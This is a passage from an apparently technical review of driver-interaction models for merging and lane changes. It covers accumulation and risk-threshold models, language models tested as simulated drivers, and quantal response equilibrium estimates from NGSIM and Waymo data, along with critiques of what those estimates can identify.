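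A merging driver has to decide before the acceleration lane ends, a limit that a left turn doesn't have. In *Now or never*, Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people videos taken from a car in an acceleration lane while another car approached in the side mirror. They pressed one key to accept the gap and another to reject it, as if instructing an AV. In 8,634 decisions, they accepted more often when the approaching car was further away and when the lane would end in 4 seconds instead of 6. Accepting took about one second and rejecting about two, with an average difference of 0.69 seconds.

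The researchers give two reasons for the difference. A driver on a ramp has to merge eventually, so accepting may be the default. The case for accepting is also strongest at the start, before the gap shrinks, as in the two-driver example above. The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. The lane was 132 metres long in every video, so the researchers shortened the time by raising the speed of the participant's car from 22 to 33 m/s. The higher speed may therefore partly explain the greater willingness to merge.

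Gap acceptance also varied with where people looked. When the lane and the approaching car each left 4 seconds, participants who took 1.3 to 1.44 seconds to decide accepted about 70% of gaps if they had spent less than 57% of that time looking at the mirror, and about 25% if they had spent more than 75%. Looking longer may have made people more cautious, or people who were already doubtful may have looked longer. The car in the mirror was a recording and could not respond, so the experiment measured participants' decisions without any negotiation.

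### When the other car slows down

The same kind of model can predict how drivers react to another vehicle's movements. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) had 19 people turn left in front of a simulated AV that had right of way. In some trials the AV braked at 4 m/s² for a second and then took a second to regain its speed. This sets the AV back only 4 metres, or about a quarter of a second, but at its slowest it looks much further off. In the faster of the two approaches, its time-to-arrival at its current speed is then 4.3 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds if it had not braked.

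The brief braking raised the odds of the participant going first by about 65%. Speeding up briefly and then braking had no detectable effect. A passive AV beside a ramp might settle a standoff with as little braking, although nobody in this study was merging. The study included no human-driven oncoming cars, so it cannot show whether people treat AVs differently from human-driven cars, which other experiments have tried to measure.

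The best model of these turns had fixed boundaries, unlike the one for the earlier left turns, and its total started closer to "go" than to "stay". *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) adds the driver's own speed to the model and reports that only the versions in which the total started closer to "overtake" for faster drivers matched all the response-time patterns. *Are you sure?* (2024) compares a single running total with two totals that race each other. Drivers' choices and response times did not distinguish between the two, but their confidence ratings favoured a single total that keeps accumulating after the decision.

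The general idea of accumulation has more support than any one version of it. Bontje and colleagues find that accumulation often describes response times better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what the driver sees at one moment, but does not always beat other models. In one study of braking, an ordinary statistical regression fitted to all the data did better. Bontje and colleagues co-wrote 23 of the 28 publications in their review. The models of single decisions in the review cover crossing, turning, overtaking, yellow lights, braking and emergency manoeuvres, but not merging.

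### Two drivers, one merge point

An accumulation model of this kind represents one person's decision and takes the other car's movement as given. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports an experiment that studied both drivers, in which nine pairs of people drove towards a shared merge point. Each driver saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one with pedals, without steering. The cars first travelled through a tunnel at about 10 m/s (36 km/h) while the drivers could only watch. The drivers then took control with 50 metres or less to go.

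The cars would collide if neither driver changed speed. Both drivers were told to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and neither had right of way. They therefore had the same role, with no active or passive driver. Nine pairs drove 110 merges each, and 28 of the 990 merges ended in a collision.

The starting positions largely determined who went first. A car's projected headway is how far ahead it would be at the merge point if both cars kept their speed. Each extra metre roughly tripled its driver's odds of going first. At the same projected headway, being 0.8 m/s faster cut the odds by a factor of about 15. This makes sense because a faster car due to arrive at the same moment is still about 4 metres behind when the drivers take control. In five of the ten conditions with unequal starts, the same car went first in every collision-free merge, whichever pair was driving.

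That result is a reason not to infer drivers' character from whether they yield. Siebinga and colleagues point to Wang and colleagues' study of recorded merges, which labelled drivers "rude" if they passed the merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. Some of the "courteous" drivers may have been further back to begin with. This problem affects Schwarting and colleagues' estimates of social value orientation less, because they take the starting position into account. Individual preferences could affect the outcome mainly when neither car had a clear advantage, and those conflicts also took longest to resolve.

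Plotted over time, the drivers' speeds formed straight lines with sharp corners. A driver would choose a pedal position, hold it, and then abruptly choose another. Siebinga and colleagues call this intermittent piecewise-constant control and argue that it contradicts models in which people continuously optimise. They think drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it no longer is. The evidence against the usual reward functions is strong, since penalising the squared difference from a desired speed produces smooth curves. The evidence against optimisation in general is weaker, because an optimising driver who found it tiresome to keep moving the pedal might also hold it still for seconds at a time.

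In most of the merges without a collision, the driver who ended up going first sped up as soon as the drivers had control, and the other slowed down. Siebinga and colleagues call this initial cooperation, which is close to Kang and Rakha's use of "cooperation" to mean that the two drivers' plans fit together. The drivers had evidently formed compatible expectations in the tunnel. Merging with the same partner 110 times may have helped them do this, and strangers on a ramp don't have that experience.

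### A plan, a belief and a risk threshold

*A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) sets out a framework for such negotiations that does not assume drivers are rational or fully know each other's strategies. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) use this framework to model the simulator experiment. Each simulated driver has a plan for their own car and a belief about where the other car will be.

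The plan is one constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The driver chooses it to minimise

Σ [(v_t − v_d)² + a_t²],

where v_t is the speed at time t, v_d the desired speed and a_t the acceleration. The formula rewards keeping to the desired speed and using the pedals gently. It contains no penalty for a collision or for getting too close.

The driver forms this belief from the other car's motion, without considering the other driver's motives. The driver sees the car's position and acceleration accurately but its speed only with noise, and extrapolates from its average acceleration over the past four seconds. Each predicted position has a spread, which widens if the car's acceleration has varied. Four seconds ahead, the main part of the spread has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres for a car that has kept a steady acceleration, and 2.2 metres for one whose recent accelerations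 have a variance of 0.5.

Perceived risk is the probability that the cars will collide, given the driver's plan and belief. The driver keeps to the plan until the risk rises above an upper threshold, then looks for a new acceleration that brings it down. Once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans a return to the original speed. Both thresholds shift with the cars' relative position and speed, to reflect the custom that the driver behind is responsible for avoiding a crash.

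In the third pair, for example, the fitted upper thresholds were about 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right, before that adjustment. At a perceived risk of 0.55, the left driver changes speed and the right driver carries on. If the left driver's response is enough, the right driver never has to act. The real pair behaved much like this, and the left driver made most of the speed changes. In a model of social preferences, the left driver might be described as more considerate, but here the two differ only in how much risk they tolerate.

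### What the model reproduces

Siebinga and colleagues simulated all 990 merges. The simulated drivers collided 29 times and left an average gap of 4.8 metres at the merge point, compared with 28 collisions and 4.5 metres for the human drivers. The model also reproduced the sharp-cornered speed traces, the effect of projected headway on who went first, and the unequal effort within pairs.

The safety margin is the most telling of these results because it emerges from this model's risk threshold. A two-by-two payoff table does not produce a gap in metres. The planners by Sadigh and colleagues do, but their reward functions include a term for distance from the other car. The straight-line speed traces are less of an achievement because the model assumes constant acceleration, though it adds an account of when the acceleration changes.

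The model differed from human behaviour in some respects. Relative speed had less effect on who went first in the model than among people. In 2 of 10 merges in one condition, a simulated driver first accelerated, then switched to braking when the other driver was already braking, and came to a complete stop. People also changed their minds, but none of them stopped completely. Human gaps varied so widely, from 0 to 9 metres for one pair in a single condition, that the model's average gap for a particular pair and condition was often wrong.

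The model has 52 adjustable numbers: ten that the researchers set by hand, six for the adjustments to the thresholds, and two thresholds for each of 18 drivers. That many would be more worrying if the researchers had fitted the thresholds to the whole merge, but they matched only how much each driver had changed speed after the first second, so the rest of the merge partly tests the model. However, they tuned some of the hand-set values to the same data and held out no drivers for a separate test. The paper also fits no rival game to these merges, so it shows that communication and risk thresholds are enough to explain the behaviour, but not that they are necessary.

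### Language models as drivers

Developers test AVs against simulated people, and fitting a model for every road layout is slow. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could simulate human drivers without any fitting. They ran OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times in each of the simulator experiment's 11 conditions, with a separate copy of the same model controlling each car.

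Once a second, each copy received a prompt with both cars' speeds, the distance between them, the distance to the merge point, the last two seconds of movement and its own previous plan. Its instructions were to avoid collisions, drive like a human, keep a conservative distance and reassess regularly. It had to choose between merging first and yielding, give a short reason, and list accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator applied the first second of these accelerations and then sent a new prompt.

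| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Average deviation from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Both drivers deviated by at least 0.5 m/s | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
| Effect of projected headway on going first | positive | positive | positive |
| Effect of higher speed on going first | negative | none detected | positive |

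(The human gap is smaller than the 4.5 metres that Siebinga and colleagues report from the same experiment.)

With both models, the car with the larger projected headway was more likely to go first, as it is with people. Both models also tended to change speed at a constant rate. The format may have encouraged this, since each prompt included the model's previous plan and the model could revise it only once a second. When the researchers removed the previous plan from the prompt, Gemini no longer changed speed at a constant rate.

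Neither model reproduced the effect of relative speed. Gemini reversed it, so the faster car tended to go first. o3's estimated effect is far too close to zero to be compatible with the human one, so the smaller number of trials does not explain its failure. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may be a poor basis for reasoning about position and speed together, or that the training data may be biased.

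The collision and cooperation figures matter more for testing AVs. Among people, both drivers changed speed substantially in about half of the merges. With o3, both did so almost every time and left more than twice the usual gap. An AV tested only against drivers like these would get more help than it would on a road. Gemini's average gap was almost the same as the human one, but a quarter of its merges ended in a collision, so a model can match the human average and still drive very unrealistically.

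Changing the prompt did not help consistently. When the researchers removed either the previous plan or the step in which the model chose to merge or yield, o3 matched all five human patterns tested. Gemini matched fewer after either change. Gemini's collision rate fell from 25% to 15% when the prompt no longer asked it to drive like a human. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better or fail in other ways.

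### What the extra detail costs

Accumulation and risk-threshold models describe when people decide and some of their typical errors, which a payoff table leaves out. A game can also allow for error by using a quantal response equilibrium, as the next section does. Players then make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, but the model doesn't predict how long they take to decide.

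The evidence for the behavioural models comes from small groups of similar people. The four experiments by Zgonnikov, Siebinga and their colleagues had 16, 24, 19 and 18 participants, nearly all in their twenties or early thirties. Participants watched videos, turned left, or used pedals while viewing the road from above, which makes speeds easier to judge. None of them steered into a lane. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) comes closer to a real ramp. Its participants wore virtual-reality headsets in pairs, saw the road from the driver's seat, and merged with each other and with an AV. De Roodt's *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions* applies the communication-based approach to highway lane changes.

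An AV would also have trouble fitting such a model to a stranger. The left-turn model has eight parameters, which Zgonnikov and colleagues estimated from more than a hundred turns per person. A risk threshold is a single number, but one merge reveals little about it. Whether the other driver acts shows only whether the risk at that moment was above the threshold. Siebinga and colleagues point out that how hard the driver brakes gives no further information about it. The AV would have to start with a model of an average driver and adjust it slowly, much as it would with a social value orientation.

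Except for the left turns in front of a simulated AV, the data behind these models come from people interacting with other human drivers or scripted cars. If the risk-threshold model also applies to AVs, it supports the earlier concern about frequent replanning. Changes in the AV's acceleration would widen the range of positions a human driver expects, so an AV that keeps adjusting may be harder to merge with than one that holds a reasonable acceleration.

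## Estimating cooperation from recorded lane changes

The payoffs in most of the worked examples so far were invented. Researchers can instead estimate payoffs by finding the values that make recorded choices most likely. Nash equilibrium is hard to use for this. If a model's only equilibrium has the passive driver yield, any other action has zero probability, and a single recorded driver who keeps speed refutes the model. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which players choose better options more often but not always.

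### An equilibrium with mistakes

Most applications use a logistic formula. A driver with two actions, a and b, chooses a with probability

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U_a − U_b))),

where U_a and U_b are the expected payoffs of the two actions. Researchers call λ the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the driver picks at random, and the larger λ is, the more reliably the driver picks the better action. Each driver's expected payoffs depend on the other's probabilities, so the two sets of probabilities have to be consistent with each other.

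With λ = 0.1, the merge table from the second section has a QRE in which the passive driver yields with probability 0.558 and the active driver merges with probability 0.446. If the passive driver yields that often, merging gives the active driver −2.75 on average and waiting gives −0.56. The difference is −2.19, so the active driver merges with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.219)) = 0.446. If the active driver merges that often, yielding gives the passive driver −1 and keeping speed gives 2 − 12 × 0.446 = −3.35 on average. The difference is 2.35, so the passive driver yields with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.235)) = 0.558.

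| λ | Active driver merges | Passive driver yields | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 70% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 98% | 2% |

As mistakes become rarer, the drivers in this table approach the equilibrium in which one merges and the other yields. But at λ = 0.5 the game also has a QRE in which the active driver merges only 3% of the time and the passive driver yields 21%. Solving the equations by repeated substitution, as above, can lead to either solution, depending on the starting values.

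QRE also removes the oddity in the second section's truck example. With λ = 0.1, truck drivers yield 48% of the time instead of 56%, and people merge in front of them 42% of the time instead of 45%. Both changes are small but in the direction most people would expect.

### Earlier estimates from motorway traffic

Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, fitted a QRE to 45 minutes of NGSIM recordings from an on-ramp to Interstate 80 in California. They counted an interaction whenever the rear of a ramp vehicle passed the front of a vehicle in the next lane. The ramp driver "merged" by taking the gap in front of that vehicle, immediately or later. The mainline driver "gave way" if the vehicle's acceleration at the moment of passing was −0.25 m/s² or lower. Excluding encounters in which either vehicle was moving slower than 10 km/h left 397 interactions.

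The payoffs depended on the vehicles' speeds, the differences between them and the distance to the end of the acceleration lane. Ramp drivers preferred to merge late, perhaps to get to the front of the queue, while mainline drivers preferred to give way early. Arbis and Dixit call this a lack of coordination.

Arbis and Dixit tested the model on ten random samples of 119 interactions that they had left out of the fitting. On average it predicted 44.7 merges, against 45.3 observed, and 25.4 cases of giving way, against 23.0. These totals match closely, but a model can predict the right number of merges and still be wrong about which drivers merged. Their manuscript also gives different rates of giving way, 54% in the full sample and 19% in the test samples, without explaining the difference. Mainline traffic was averaging about 17 km/h, so some of the drivers counted as giving way may only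 have been slowing for the queue ahead.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) also used NGSIM data to model discretionary lane changes in *Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium*. They report that more than 91.5% of their model's predictions agreed with the recordings and that the model predicted better than the game by Talebpour and colleagues. They also found that drivers became more rational as a decision went on, and suggest this is because drivers became more aware of their surroundings.

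*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses separate values of λ for the turning and oncoming drivers, and each value varies with the driver's distance from the point where their paths cross. *EvoQRE* (2026) uses QRE to simulate imperfectly rational drivers in AV tests.

### Lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars

Chung and colleagues studied mixed traffic using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's AVs recorded in six American cities. They assigned each vehicle to the nearest lane centre and looked for switches to an adjacent lane, leaving out turns and movements inside intersections. They kept a lane change only if the recording included both a lead and a passive vehicle and the average speed was below 25 m/s (90 km/h).

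This left 7,636 lane changes. In 5,397 of them, both the active and the passive vehicle were HDVs. An HDV moved in front of an AV in 1,706, and an AV moved in front of an HDV in 533. The dataset has no lane changes between two AVs.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked the dataset against their own helicopter footage of driverless robotaxis, filmed in and around Phoenix in January 2023. For each lane change, they tracked the robotaxi's movement and its distance and speed relative to the lead and lag vehicles over six seconds. They measured how much any two lane changes differed, allowing for differences in timing and for measurement error in the Phoenix data.

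The 13 lane changes from Phoenix differed from 200 in the Waymo dataset more than those 200 differed from each other (p = 0.0086). The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test shuffles 22,500 pairwise differences as if they were independent, but 2,600 of them involve the same 13 lane changes. Zhang and colleagues consider the size of the difference more informative than the p-value.

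Their other comparisons gave similar results. When a traffic light turned green, AVs in Phoenix followed the car ahead with a headway of about two seconds, shorter than any AV headway in the same situation in the Waymo dataset. Braking to a stop also differed between the two sources. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo dataset contains too few short headways and too little hard braking.

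They discuss two possible reasons. Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's path using later as well as earlier sensor readings, which can remove abrupt movements. The driving also dates from before 2021, and AV software has changed since. Because the two datasets differ in city, year and method of recording, the comparison cannot separate these causes. All 13 Phoenix lane changes were by AVs, so it also cannot show how accurately the Waymo dataset represents human lane changes.

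Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar all worked on this validation study. In their paper on lane changes, they cite it and say they focus on method rather than on conclusions from the Waymo data. But they also describe their results as the first empirical evidence of social dilemmas in lane changing in mixed traffic, which is a conclusion from the data. It seems fairer to judge the paper mainly as a trial of the method.

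### Sorting drivers into two groups

Chung and colleagues first identified which vehicles had cooperated by using k-means clustering, which divides cases into a chosen number of groups. The algorithm places a centre for each group, assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers sorted active vehicles into two groups using ten features, and passive vehicles into two groups using four. Based on the group averages, they labelled the gentler group of active vehicles and the slowing group of passive vehicles "cooperative".

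| Average in each group | Cooperative | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Active: duration of lane change | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Active: angle when crossing into the lane | 4.1° | 6.3° |
| Active: change in speed | −0.2 m/s | +1.4 m/s |
| Passive: change in speed | −5.0 m/s | +1.5 m/s |
| Passive: hardest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

A statistical test found that the two groups differed in each role (p < 0.0001). This was almost bound to happen, because k-means had formed the groups to be as distinct as possible on the same features, and it would also split a population of very similar drivers in two. The test is therefore not evidence that there are two kinds of driver.

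In the active role, 69.0% of AVs and 57.9% of HDVs were cooperative. In the passive role, the figures were 33.1% and 26.1%. Chung and colleagues do not split the HDV figures by opponent, but this can be done from their outcome counts.

| Vehicle and opponent | Cooperative as active vehicle | Cooperative as passive vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| AV with HDV | 69.0% | 33.1% |
| HDV with AV | 61.4% | 32.5% |
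| HDV with HDV | 56.9% | 25.5% |

Human-driven vehicles were cooperative more often with automated vehicles than with each other, by 4.5 percentage points when active and 7.0 when passive. If the lane changes are independent, each difference is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either one.

When one of the vehicles was an AV, the passive vehicle was cooperative about a third of the time, whether it was the AV or the HDV. This does not establish that people were being considerate to AVs. AVs could yield more readily and people could also yield more readily to them, but lane changes involving AVs could also have happened in different places or traffic. Measurement may also have affected the result. In lane changes involving an AV, one vehicle carried the sensors, while two HDVs could be further from the sensors or partly hidden. Errors in the HDVs' recorded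 positions would make their driving look less smooth, and most of the features for active vehicles measure smoothness.

### Why the passive vehicle slowed

Chung and colleagues think the cooperative passive vehicles slowed down to make room. A passive driver travelling 5 m/s faster than the car moving in would need to slow by that much, as on the ramp in the first section. But a driver approaching a red light might slow by the same amount whether or not anyone changed lanes.

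Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that about 68% of the dataset's scenarios involve intersections with signals, and that 71.7% of the signal states are missing or unknown. Chung and colleagues' model includes no signal states. It includes the lead vehicle's speed and acceleration before the lane change, which might show that a queue is already slowing, but not that a light is about to change.

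Yan and colleagues have published a version of the dataset with the missing signals filled in, so researchers could repeat the sorting without vehicles that faced a red light. But Yan and colleagues inferred the signals partly from how vehicles moved, so a driver's braking for a merging car could count as evidence of a red light. It would be simpler to check whether the lead vehicle slowed at the same time, since it had no reason to brake for a car moving in behind it.

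Even a passive driver who brakes for the active vehicle may not be cooperating in the ordinary sense, because passive drivers also brake in what Hidas called a forced lane change. Chung and colleagues calculated speed change from average speeds before and after the lane change, so this measure does not distinguish a driver who opened a gap early from one who braked hard to avoid a collision. Some of the 676 events in which the active vehicle was classified as defecting and the passive vehicle as cooperative were probably forced lane changes.

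The data also leave out failed attempts, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore exclude the clearest refusals, in which the passive driver closes the gap and keeps the other car out. This can distort comparisons between AVs and HDVs. Suppose drivers try to move in front of 1,000 HDVs, of which 200 slow down, 500 hold their speed but leave enough room, and 300 block the move. The recordings contain 700 completed lane changes, and 29% of the passive vehicles in them are cooperative. Now suppose drivers try to move in front of 1,000 AVs, of which 200 slow down and 800 hold their speed but leave enough room. All 1,000 lane changes are completed, and 20% of the passive vehicles are cooperative. The AVs would look less cooperative than the HDVs, even though they never blocked a lane change.

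### From choices to payoffs

After labelling the vehicles, Chung and colleagues estimated how each driver valued the four possible outcomes. They described the situation before each lane change with 11 variables: the speeds of the three vehicles, how much those speeds varied, their accelerations, and the time gaps to the lead and passive vehicles. Each payoff is a weighted sum of these variables plus a constant, except that the payoff when both vehicles defect is always zero. The weights and constants depend on the role, the outcome and the type of encounter (an AV facing an HDV, an HDV facing an AV, or an HDV facing an HDV). The model therefore has 216 weights and constants, plus six values of λ, one for each combination of role and type of encounter.

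The computer searched for the values that gave the recorded choices the highest probability, with a small penalty for large weights. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the drivers' choices. It is negative, and closer to zero is better. The full model reached −7,521, against −10,542 for a model with constants only. McFadden's pseudo-R² is one minus the ratio of the first number to the second, which gives 0.287.

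That comparison overstates the model's improvement, because the reported baseline is hardly better than predicting every choice with a coin toss, which would give a log-likelihood of −10,586. The paper's outcome counts imply that a model with only constants can do much better. With each driver cooperating at the average rate for their role and type of encounter, the log-likelihood is about −9,640, and the full model's pseudo-R² against that baseline falls to 0.22. The 11 variables still clearly help to predict what drivers do, but less than reported.

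Chung and colleagues also tested the model on ten random samples not used to fit it, each with 2,291 lane changes. On average, it predicted 1,342 cooperative active vehicles and 633 cooperative passive vehicles, compared with actual counts of 1,347 and 631. They consider this strong performance, but applying the overall rates of cooperation to every lane change gives 1,345 and 634, which is about as close and uses no information about individual lane changes.

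Predicting individual events is harder. The F1 score combines how often the model is right when it predicts an outcome with the share of events with that outcome that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.61 when only the active vehicle cooperated, the most common outcome, and 0.34 when only the passive vehicle did, the rarest. Its average over the four outcomes was 0.48. These results imply that the model predicted about 53% of events correctly, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common outcome. Chung and colleagues call this performance moderate and point out that their two kinds of driving are harder to tell apart than merging and not merging.

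None of this tests whether drivers were playing a game. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that a QRE can match any pattern of choices in any game of this kind unless the researcher restricts the form that mistakes can take. The logistic formula restricts that form, but the payoffs here are also free to vary. A more informative test would compare the model with two ordinary logistic regressions, one for each role, in which neither driver anticipates the other. If the game model predicted no better than the regressions, its payoffs would offer a way to interpret the choices but would not improve predictions.

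### Dilemmas in the payoff tables

Chung and colleagues used the estimated weights to build a payoff table for each lane change, then applied the four conditions for a social dilemma from the first section to each driver separately. The lane change was a dilemma for the active vehicle in 269 of the 7,636 events (about 4%) and for the passive vehicle in 848 (11%).

| Events that are a dilemma | Active vehicle | Passive vehicle |
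|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag Hunt | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| **Total** | **269** | **848** |

Both drivers faced a dilemma in only 33 events, all between human-driven vehicles. In 18 of those, both drivers faced the same kind of dilemma. Very few events would therefore count as dilemmas under the stricter conditions in *Fairness over Equality*, which require both players to have the same motive for defecting.

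Chicken is rare in this table, although the first section described two cars side by side at the end of a ramp as a game of Chicken. The recordings come mostly from city streets rather than ramps, and excluding failed attempts removes many of the encounters in which neither driver gave way. There is also a more basic reason to doubt all the numbers in the table.

### What a choice cannot reveal

The model learns payoffs only from choices, and choices depend only on differences between payoffs. Chung and colleagues do not discuss what this means for their dilemma test, but it follows from their formula. Let p be the probability that the passive driver cooperates. The active driver's expected payoff is pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating and pT + (1 − p)P from defecting. The difference is

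U_C − U_D = p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P).

R and T appear only as R − T, and S and P only as S − P, so the choices can reveal at most these two differences. Adding the same number to both R and T leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The same is true for the passive driver.

The two differences determine whether there is greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), but not whether R > P, which the test also requires. Setting P to zero does not help, because R and T can still rise or fall together. The conditions R > S and 2R > T + S have the same problem. With the same recorded choices, every event with greed or fear counts as a dilemma if R and T are both high enough, and none does if both are low enough.

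In one of the paper's payoff tables, for a lane change between two HDVs, the active driver's R, S, T and P are −0.030, −0.140, −0.433 and 0. This is not a dilemma, because R is below P. Adding just 0.1 to R and T makes them 0.070 and −0.333, and the game then meets all four conditions, with fear as the reason to defect. In both cases, the model predicts that the active driver cooperates with probability 59% and the passive driver with probability 82%.

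The number added to R and T represents how much the active driver benefits from the passive driver's cooperation, whatever the active driver does. Most drivers probably like it when others make room. But the active driver cannot choose what the passive driver does, so this benefit cannot be estimated from the active driver's choices.

The passive driver's payoffs in the same event show the problem with reading these numbers literally. If the active vehicle defects, the passive driver gets 2.08 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, which is plausible because a driver does better to slow down when someone cuts in sharply. But if both cooperate, the passive driver gets −1.96. Taken at face value, this means the driver would much rather brake for an aggressive lane change than for a gentle one. Only the first comparison uses a difference that affects choices.

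The penalty for large weights does not resolve this. Suppose the choices require a weight in R to exceed the matching weight in T by 1. The pairs 1 and 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and 0 and −1 all satisfy this and have the same penalty. The method as described does not favour any of them, so the result presumably depends on where the search began. The problem also affects the paper's evolutionary simulation, in which vehicles tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

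Even R − T and S − P are hard to separate. If p were the same in every lane change, only one weighted sum of the two could be estimated from the choices. In the model p does vary, but it depends on the same 11 variables as the active driver's payoffs, so the two differences can be separated only through the model's assumption that payoffs are weighted sums of those variables. A variable that affected only the passive driver's payoffs would provide better evidence, because it would change p without changing the active driver's payoffs.

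### The rationality ranking

The estimated values of λ have a similar problem.

| Estimated λ | Active vehicle | Passive vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| AV with HDV | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| HDV with AV | 1.54 | 2.35 |
| HDV with HDV | 1.23 | 1.87 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that passive vehicles are more rational than active ones, that AVs are generally more consistent than HDVs, and that people behave more consistently towards AVs than towards each other. In their figures, however, passive HDVs facing an AV have a higher λ than passive AVs.

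The larger problem, which the paper also does not discuss, is that these values have no fixed scale. In the choice formula, λ multiplies the difference between two payoffs, and every payoff is a weighted sum, so the weights and λ affect choices only through their product. Doubling λ and halving all the weights for that role and type of encounter leaves every probability, and so the likelihood, unchanged. Fitting the model therefore cannot distinguish a driver with weak preferences who makes few mistakes from one with strong preferences who makes many.

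Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that λ is measured in units of inverse utility, so rescaling the payoffs rescales λ. This is not a problem in a laboratory game, because the experimenter sets the payoffs, and Haile and colleagues note that λ is then easy to estimate. On a road, both λ and the payoffs are unknown. Because λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, Wang and colleagues' finding that drivers become more rational during a decision is meaningful only if that scale stays fixed throughout.

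The penalty does distinguish between large and small weights, but it makes the reported values harder to explain. Because it applies to the weights and not to λ, raising λ and shrinking the weights to compensate would always reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. A complete search should therefore push λ to 10, the limit Chung and colleagues set. None of the six reported values of λ is above 2.4, which suggests that the search stopped early. If so, the ranking may partly reflect where the search started.

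One solution is not to estimate λ. Arbis and Dixit's formula omits it, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for every driver. Comparing drivers' rationality would require a payoff that is the same for all of them. If a researcher assumed that every driver minds a one-second delay equally, λ and the other payoffs could be measured relative to that delay. But under that assumption, a driver who reacted strongly to delays would look more rational, when they may only have been in a hurry.

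The dilemma test needs a different assumption, one that links the payoffs when the other driver cooperates to those when the other driver defects. Arbis and Dixit's game assumes that not merging is worth the same to the ramp driver whether or not the mainline driver gives way. R can then be compared with P, but the result depends on whether the assumption is true. It was false in the merge table from the second section, where a driver who waited did worse if the passive vehicle slowed down beside them.

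Researchers could also measure the payoffs directly, for example as the time each driver lost, how hard they braked and how close they came to a collision. Leibo and colleagues could calculate payoff tables for their simulated players because they had set the rewards themselves. For real drivers, someone would still have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one episode of hard braking. With more accurate recordings, researchers could measure these outcomes and sort drivers into groups more reliably, but they still could not tell from choices alone whether R is greater than P.

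## Whether people drive differently around automated vehicles

In Chung and colleagues' recordings, human drivers cooperated slightly more often with AVs than with each other. Game theory predicts the opposite if people know that an AV will yield, because they can then take advantage of it.

### The crossing game

The best-known version of this prediction is about pedestrians. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of Chicken. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians on most streets today give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be inattentive or drunk. An AV that reliably stops removes most of that danger, so people can walk out in front of it as long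 as it has room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, this would slow AVs in city traffic, which may hold back their adoption.

In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to crossing at once and −10,000 to being hit. Crossing is worthwhile only if the car's chance of failing to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000 and AVs 1 time in 100,000, the pedestrian waits for the human driver but walks out in front of the AV.

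This only works if the pedestrian can tell AVs from human-driven cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that AVs will arrive gradually and pedestrians may not recognise them, so pedestrians may keep waiting until they are sure a car has seen them. With the numbers above, a pedestrian who cannot tell the difference should wait unless AVs make up at least about 91% of traffic.

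Drivers who want to change lanes risk much less than pedestrians do, but they often hold back because the driver behind might not make room. An AV that always makes room removes this deterrent, so people are likely to cut in front of AVs more often and into shorter gaps.

### Three explanations for a shorter gap

Shorter gaps in front of AVs would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because they have at least three possible explanations. Drivers may be exploiting AVs by taking room that a human would have refused to give and leaving the AV to brake. They may instead be leaving shorter gaps because they correctly trust AVs. If AVs brake more smoothly and reliably than people do, 8 metres in front of an AV may be as safe as 10 metres in front of a human driver. Finally, the AVs and HDVs may have been in different traffic when researchers measured the gaps. AVs might, for instance, spend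 more time on fast roads or leave more space ahead of themselves.

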